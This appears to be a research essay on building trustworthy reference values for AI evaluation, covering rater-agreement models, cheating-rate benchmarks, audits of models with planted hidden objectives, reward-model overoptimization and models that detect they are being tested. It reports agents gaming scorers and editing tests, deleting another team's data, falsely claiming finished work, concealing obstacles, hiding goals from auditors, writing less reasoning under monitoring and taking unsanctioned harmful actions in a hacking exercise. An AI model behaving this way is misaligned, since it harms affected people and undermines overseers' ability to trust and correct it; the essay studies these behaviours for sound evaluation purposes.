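Each of these references needs a stated uncertainty, but there are usually no known answers to check raters against. In 1979 Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate raters' error rates from their agreement alone. Their model assumes that every item has one true answer, that each rater has fixed error rates, and that raters make mistakes independently. The method starts with the majority verdict on each item and estimates each rater's error rates against those verdicts. It then recalculates the verdicts, giving more weight to accurate raters, and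 repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

A simple case shows why this can work. Suppose three raters have accuracies c₁, c₂ and c₃ and are equally likely to err in either direction. Raters 1 and 2 agree when both are right or both are wrong:

A₁₂ = c₁c₂ + (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)

Writing s for 2c − 1 turns this into 2A₁₂ − 1 = s₁s₂. The three pairs of raters give three such equations, and solving them for the first rater gives

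s₁² = (2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₁₃ − 1) / (2A₂₃ − 1)

If raters 1 and 2 agree on 74 per cent of items, 1 and 3 on 66 per cent, and 2 and 3 on 62 per cent, then s₁² is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, where s₁ is twice rater 1's accuracy minus 1. Rater 1 is therefore right 90 per cent of the time, and the same method gives 80 per cent for rater 2 and 70 per cent for rater 3.

Now suppose that in a fifth of the comparisons the worse answer sounds more authoritative, and all three raters respond to how answers sound. They agree with one another as often as before, so the model still estimates their accuracies at 90, 80 and 70 per cent, although the true figures are 74, 68 and 62. Adding raters with the same weakness would only make the wrong estimate more precise. Fact-checking a sample of the answers could expose the problem, because it adds information that the votes don't contain.

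The simple formula can be very misleading, as the GPT-3.5-Turbo battles show. It gives the Arena crowd an accuracy of 87 per cent and the two fact-checking experts 83 and 95 per cent, putting the crowd ahead of one expert. But the formula counts agreement as accuracy, and much of the agreement came from everyone's tendency to pick GPT-4-Turbo. The full model allows different error rates in each direction, but it can't detect a mistake that all the raters share.

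Comparing the model's labels with a plain majority vote also doesn't help much, because a shared mistake would affect both. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) made this comparison for four people's judgements of 60 pairs of texts and found moderately strong agreement.

### Disagreement as error or as part of the quantity

The Dawid–Skene model treats all disagreement as error, since it assumes one true answer. Preference datasets often rest on a similar assumption. MultiPref, for instance, assumes that raters within a group don't vary, which Jha showed to be false.

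Other researchers regard disagreement as information. In an example from *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven people compared two answers and all found the first warmer and the second more direct, but they split three to four on which was better overall. Nobody had misread the answers; they presumably weighted warmth and directness differently. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) draws a similar conclusion from reasonable disagreements among three experts, and argues against treating expert labels as ground truth.

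Researchers may treat some disagreement between judges as error and some as real differences in preference, even within one study. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) had six people judge 120 pairs of answers. It excluded one person who agreed with the others less than they agreed among themselves (0.49 against 0.56), then kept all the disagreements among the remaining five as part of the reference. The agreement figures can't show whether the excluded person was careless or had unusual but sincere preferences.

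Asking the same people the same questions twice can show whether a split vote reflects indecision or disagreement. Suppose model A gets 60 per cent of a panel's votes. Everyone may be undecided and pick A with a probability of 60 per cent, or 60 per cent of people may always prefer A and the rest always prefer B. Both panels produce the same Arena score. But if everyone votes again on the same answers, with no memory of their first choice, people in the undecided panel will repeat their vote 52 per cent of the time, while those in the divided panel will always repeat it.

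Disagreement in real panels is probably a mixture of noise and real differences in preference. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of answers, then judged the same pairs again three days later. Their "slightly better" verdicts were so inconsistent that the researchers tested models only on the "much better" ones. Close calls therefore contain a good deal of noise. The differences between age groups in HUMAINE are harder to dismiss as noise, because random inconsistency tends to average out over thousands of votes.

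A person can vote consistently and still be mistaken, for example by choosing the wrong cake pan twice. Whether that counts as an error depends on the measurand. If the measurand is the answer British adults would pick, the vote is correct data, and so is a stable division between young and old. A panel should publish that division as part of its result and include only people's inconsistency and the sampling error in its uncertainty budget. If the measurand is the answer that serves people's considered interests, the cake-pan vote is an error, but the disagreement about warmth and directness may not be.

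## References whose true value is known by construction

Experts and panels must judge which of two answers is better, and they often disagree. Researchers can avoid much of this disagreement by building test cases whose correct reading they know in advance. They can set a task whose result a program can check, train a model to have a particular fault, or declare that one piece of software defines what people prefer.

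### Counting what a model did

Some tasks leave a record that shows whether a model did what the user asked, so evaluators don't have to judge which answer they prefer. A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof, and a log shows which files an agent deleted. An evaluator can also compare the log with the agent's closing message to check whether the agent reported its work truthfully.

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests, in December 2026. It includes a count of cheating, or reward hacking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the method, which runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it should respect. For example, an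 agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

The measurand is the share of runs in which the agent cheats, averaged over the 25 scenarios. Gray Swan had results for 20 models, including these:

| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
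| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Unlike Arena scores, these rates have a true zero, so their ratios are meaningful. Grok 4.7 cheated about 12 times as often as Opus 5.5. But the interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 7 to 42, even before counting the uncertainty in Grok's rate. At the top of the ranking, a model that cheated in only one of its 125 runs (five in each of 25 scenarios) would score 0.8 per cent. The tracker can separate a model that rarely cheats from one that often does, but it can't reliably order the best few.

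### What counts as cheating

The rate also depends on the rules of the task and on how hard someone looks for violations. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 1,518 runs of 22 models on 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions. With the ordinary instructions, 37.1 per cent of successes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution. Excluding these successes lowers the average success rate from 41.5 to 26.1 per cent. Two earlier audits had found cheating in 0.3 per cent of logs and in 3.4 per cent of successes. They counted differently and probably covered older models, so error explains at most part of the gap. Even so, a reader who saw only the 0.3 per cent figure could have missed the problem.

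Instructions that listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure cut the tendency to cheat from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, though four models cheated more under some of the stricter prompts. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Simple changes to the environment that closed off the shortcuts reduced cheating by the same models by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7 per cent, which implies a fall from about 6.5 to 0.8 per cent. A cheating rate therefore depends on the instructions and the environment as well as the model, so it needs a written protocol, as Rockwell hardness does.

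A measured cheating rate also depends on how much of the cheating is detected. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to search agents' logs for actions outside a task's scope or against its rules. According to a Chinese news report, 茄子's *最新安全评估报告* (2026), this monitor found cheating in 67 of GPT-5.4's 475 runs (14.1 per cent), and the lowest rate among the five models tested was 7.8 per cent. AISI calls its results lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. If the monitor raised no false alarms but caught only 80 per cent of cheating, GPT-5.4's true rate would be 14.1/0.8, or 17.6 per cent.

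This is the same correction as for an LLM judge, but here people can establish the right answer by reading the log. NIST had people confirm every successful case of cheating it reported in its own audit, though it couldn't rule out cases its tool had missed.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents problems that they could solve honestly or by editing the test files. It looked for cheating with hidden tests, LLM judges and a check for edited files, and compared the results with human review. The LLM judges were highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests added little. Because a file check and a language model work so differently, their agreement is better evidence than agreement between two language models.

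### What a low rate leaves out

A model that never cheats could still flatter its users, give bad advice about a resignation letter or help someone build a weapon. Gray Swan measures some of these separately. Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6 per cent of runs, and scored 17.0 per cent on sycophancy and 30.7 per cent on dark patterns, which are manipulative tactics like those of websites that make subscriptions hard to cancel. There is no formula for combining the three into a measure of alignment, and choosing the weights would reintroduce preferences.

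Honest reporting is also a separate matter from cheating. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that most of the models in AISI's study would not admit to cheating when asked. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on "blocker deception", where a model conceals that something stopped it from finishing. GPT-6.2 Astra has the tracker's lowest cheating rate, but in two of OpenAI's tests it failed more often than its predecessor to mention obstacles such as missing files.

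A low cheating rate on easy tasks may not hold on difficult ones. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more often on harder variants. Training seems to suppress cheating mainly when an honest solution is achievable. A rate of 0.8 per cent therefore needs a stated range of validity, as a benchmark's conversion curve does.

The best check on commutability is to measure how often the same behaviour occurs in ordinary use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2 per cent. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then said it had converted the tests. If evaluators had such rates for each model on the tracker, they could see whether the models that cheat most in the 25 scenarios also mislead real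 users most. Nobody appears to have made that comparison.

A model can't pass a log check by being charming, which is a clear advantage over votes. Developers can still train on similar scenarios. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to limit this, but Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders can't easily tell whether training has made a model better behaved or merely taught it to game alignment benchmarks. Gray Swan's position also resembles Arena's, because it pays for its public tests itself but sells private ones to AI developers.

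### Models with planted flaws

A laboratory can check a cholesterol test with serum of known cholesterol concentration. Similarly, researchers can check an alignment test by training a model to have a known fault and seeing whether the test detects it.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic built a model with a known hidden objective in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They generated documents describing 52 made-up biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and trained a model further on them. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and to conceal its aim. The finished model also exploited the five biases held out as a check, which suggested that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models and not just 47 separate habits.

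Four teams who knew nothing about this training then investigated the model. Three teams, which had access to the model's weights and training data, found the hidden aim. The fourth could only send the model prompts and did not find it. The detection rate of three out of four has a 95 per cent interval of 19 to 99 per cent, and an outside evaluator will often have no more access than the team that failed.

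Software can repeat an audit many more times. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Anthropic set AI agents to investigate the same model. A single investigation found the hidden aim 13 per cent of the time, and pooling the findings of many raised this to 42 per cent.

Detection rates are useful because they show how much a clean result is worth. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has a serious hidden flaw. An audit that catches 42 per cent of such flaws and never raises a false alarm finds nothing. The chance of a flaw is now

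(0.20 × 0.58) / (0.20 × 0.58 + 0.80) = 0.127

or about 13 per cent. The audit has provided some reassurance, but much less than "no problems found" suggests. The calculation also needs the false-alarm rate, so evaluators have to include ordinary models among the planted ones. Otherwise a test that condemned every model would get a perfect score.

One model with one flaw can't represent all the ways a model might go wrong. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore provides 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, including flattery and secret political loyalties. The models are also trained not to confess. Flaws planted through fictional documents were easier to find than flaws planted through examples of the behaviour, so an audit's detection rate depended partly on how the researchers had made the model. This limits the models' use as reference materials.

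### Does a planted flaw resemble a natural one?

A planted flaw may not respond to a test the way a natural flaw does, which is a commutability problem, as with processed reference blood. The planted flaw can be unusually easy to find because its training left traces that ordinary training would not. It could also be unusually hard to find, since researchers train models with planted flaws to deny them, and a natural flaw may come with no such training.

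Researchers can make the process more natural by letting a flaw develop from a plausible training mistake. *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* tested whether a habit of cheating the scoring rule on mostly harmless tasks spread to other tasks. Faisal mentions Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. Such models are closer to what might go wrong by accident, but researchers know less precisely what they have learned, so the reference value is less certain.

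Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats this kind of evidence with some caution. It gives four arguments that Anthropic's models don't have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. The argument based on experience with "adversarially-designed training processes" concludes only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely".

Planting flaws in a model could answer a narrower question about preference scores with less risk, because the experiment doesn't depend on finding anything hidden. A group could train several versions of one model that flatter users in 0, 10, 20 and 40 per cent of suitable conversations, then enter them on Arena and run them through automatic benchmarks. If scores rose with the planted rate, the slope would show how many points flattery adds with voters and with each judge. The versions would have to match in other respects, and the result would apply only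 to this style of flattery, but the experiment would measure a bias that agreement between the judge and the voters can't reveal.

### Declaring a reward model to be the truth

Simulations use no human raters. Researchers define one reward model's scores as what people really want and measure how far everything else departs from them.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used this method in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models on its labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.

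As optimisation went on, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and fell. The researchers measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which describes how far the model's answers have moved from those it started with. They fitted these curves to the gold score R:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

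Here α describes how quickly optimisation helps at first, and β how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, equivalent to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. The gold score there is 1.25, whereas the best of 60,000 answers would score only 1.16, although its proxy score would be higher. In the experiments, the gold score rose further before falling when the proxy was larger.

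Later work used the same idea to test remedies and other training methods. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, made a quarter of the gold labels wrong to imitate human error. Optimising cautiously against several proxies at once almost eliminated the fall in gold score under best-of-n sampling. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, show a similar decline, sometimes within the first pass through the data.

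The curve gives reason to doubt that a preference benchmark's calibration will hold once developers start optimising for the benchmark. A judge that tracks voters well among ordinary models corresponds to the rising part of the curve, but a model trained hard to score well with that judge may be on the falling part, where a higher win rate means a worse model. The experiments can't show where the peak is for real voters, since α and β depend on the proxy and the gold model.

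The gold score has no uncertainty only because researchers define it as the truth. The gold model in the 2022 study was itself trained on human comparisons, so it presumably shares some of people's weaknesses, though it is more consistent than they are. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that training on human labels produced the rise and fall, as did training on labels from a varied group of simulated annotators with random errors, but a single, consistent simulated annotator did not reproduce it. Simulated preferences can therefore behave quite differently from real ones unless researchers check them against people. They are best suited to testing statistical methods, as Landesberg and Narayan did with GPT-5's ratings.

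### When the model suspects a test

Unlike the weight of a bag of apples, a model's behaviour may change when its input looks like a test. This affects any measurement that counts behaviours, including searches for planted flaws.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Anthropic looked inside the model for signs that it also acted on that possibility, and *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports the results. In 43 per cent of transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit, a reviewer judged that awareness of a test had affected a substantive choice, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. As cheema points out, Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how far the awareness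 changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

A simple model shows what evaluators need to know. Let r_s be the rate of bad behaviour when the model suspects a test, and r_n the rate when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in a share a of test runs and a share b of real uses, then

test rate − real rate = (a − b)(r_s − r_n)

The test is commutable with real use if the model is suspicious equally often in both, or if suspicion does not change its behaviour. cheema calls the second condition evaluation invariance. Suppose the model misbehaves 1 per cent of the time when suspicious and 10 per cent otherwise, and is suspicious in 96 per cent of test runs but only 5 per cent of real uses. Its misbehaviour rate is then 1.4 per cent in the test and 9.6 per cent in real use.

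More test runs help very little, because only about 40 in every 1,000 would show how this model acts when it suspects nothing. If it behaved well in all 1,000, an evaluator might put the 95 per cent upper limit on the rate of bad behaviour at 0.3 per cent, but the limit based on the 40 unsuspicious runs alone is about 7 per cent. Even those 40 may be unrepresentative, because a model is presumably less suspicious of the easiest or most lifelike tasks.

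Evaluators could also misclassify some of the 40, because a model that can do a lot of reasoning without writing it out could suspect a test and never mention it. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out its reasoning, could solve problems that take a strong mathematics student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about 6 minutes. OpenAI has found that its agents write less of their reasoning when told they are being monitored.

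A model that suspects it is being tested can also look worse than it would be in real use. In July 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often concluded on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. But it frequently attacked even where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people, which weakens the argument that it would have been more careful had it believed the targets were real. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the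 model believes it is in a simulation.

Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause is improved training or awareness of being tested. Either would produce a low test rate. To choose between them, evaluators would have to estimate r_s − r_n, for example by running versions of the same task that differ only in how artificial they look.

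More lifelike tests would reduce *a*. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) advises software builders to use realistic data and tool responses, because inconsistencies can show a model that it is being tested. Counting bad behaviour in real sessions avoids the problem most directly, but the evaluator has not built those cases and must rely on a monitor to find the behaviour. It is therefore hard to get both realism and a known true value.

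### The candidates compared

No candidate passes all six tests. For planted flaws, "resists training" refers to the audit, because auditors could tune their methods to flaws they already know about. Where there is little evidence, the entries are judgements.

| Candidate | Value set without votes or tested models | Uncertainty can be stated | Stable | Commutable with ordinary use | Resists training | Covers alignment |
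|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert adjudication | Yes on facts, less so on taste | Partly, as experts can share errors | Yes on facts | Yes, with real prompts | Yes on facts, no on taste | Mostly accuracy |
| Representative panel | Partly, as models write the options | Yes for sampling, not shared errors | Unproven | Partly, depending on the topics | No, flattery can work | Partly, many ties on safety |
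| Judgement after the outcome | Yes, if the outcome is clear | Partly | Partly, as standards can rise | Promising, with few studies | Better than immediate ratings | Only outcomes users notice |
| Checkable outcomes | Yes | Yes, including missed cases | Yes, if the tasks stay fixed | Doubtful if models suspect a test | Partly, with private tasks | Only the behaviour counted |
| Planted flaws | Yes | Partly, as training may not instil exactly the intended flaw | Yes, with frozen models | Unproven for natural flaws | Partly, with secret flaws | Only the flaws planted |
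| Simulated preferences | Yes, by declaration | Exact within the simulation | Yes, with a frozen reward model | Weak without checks against people | No | No, useful for testing methods |
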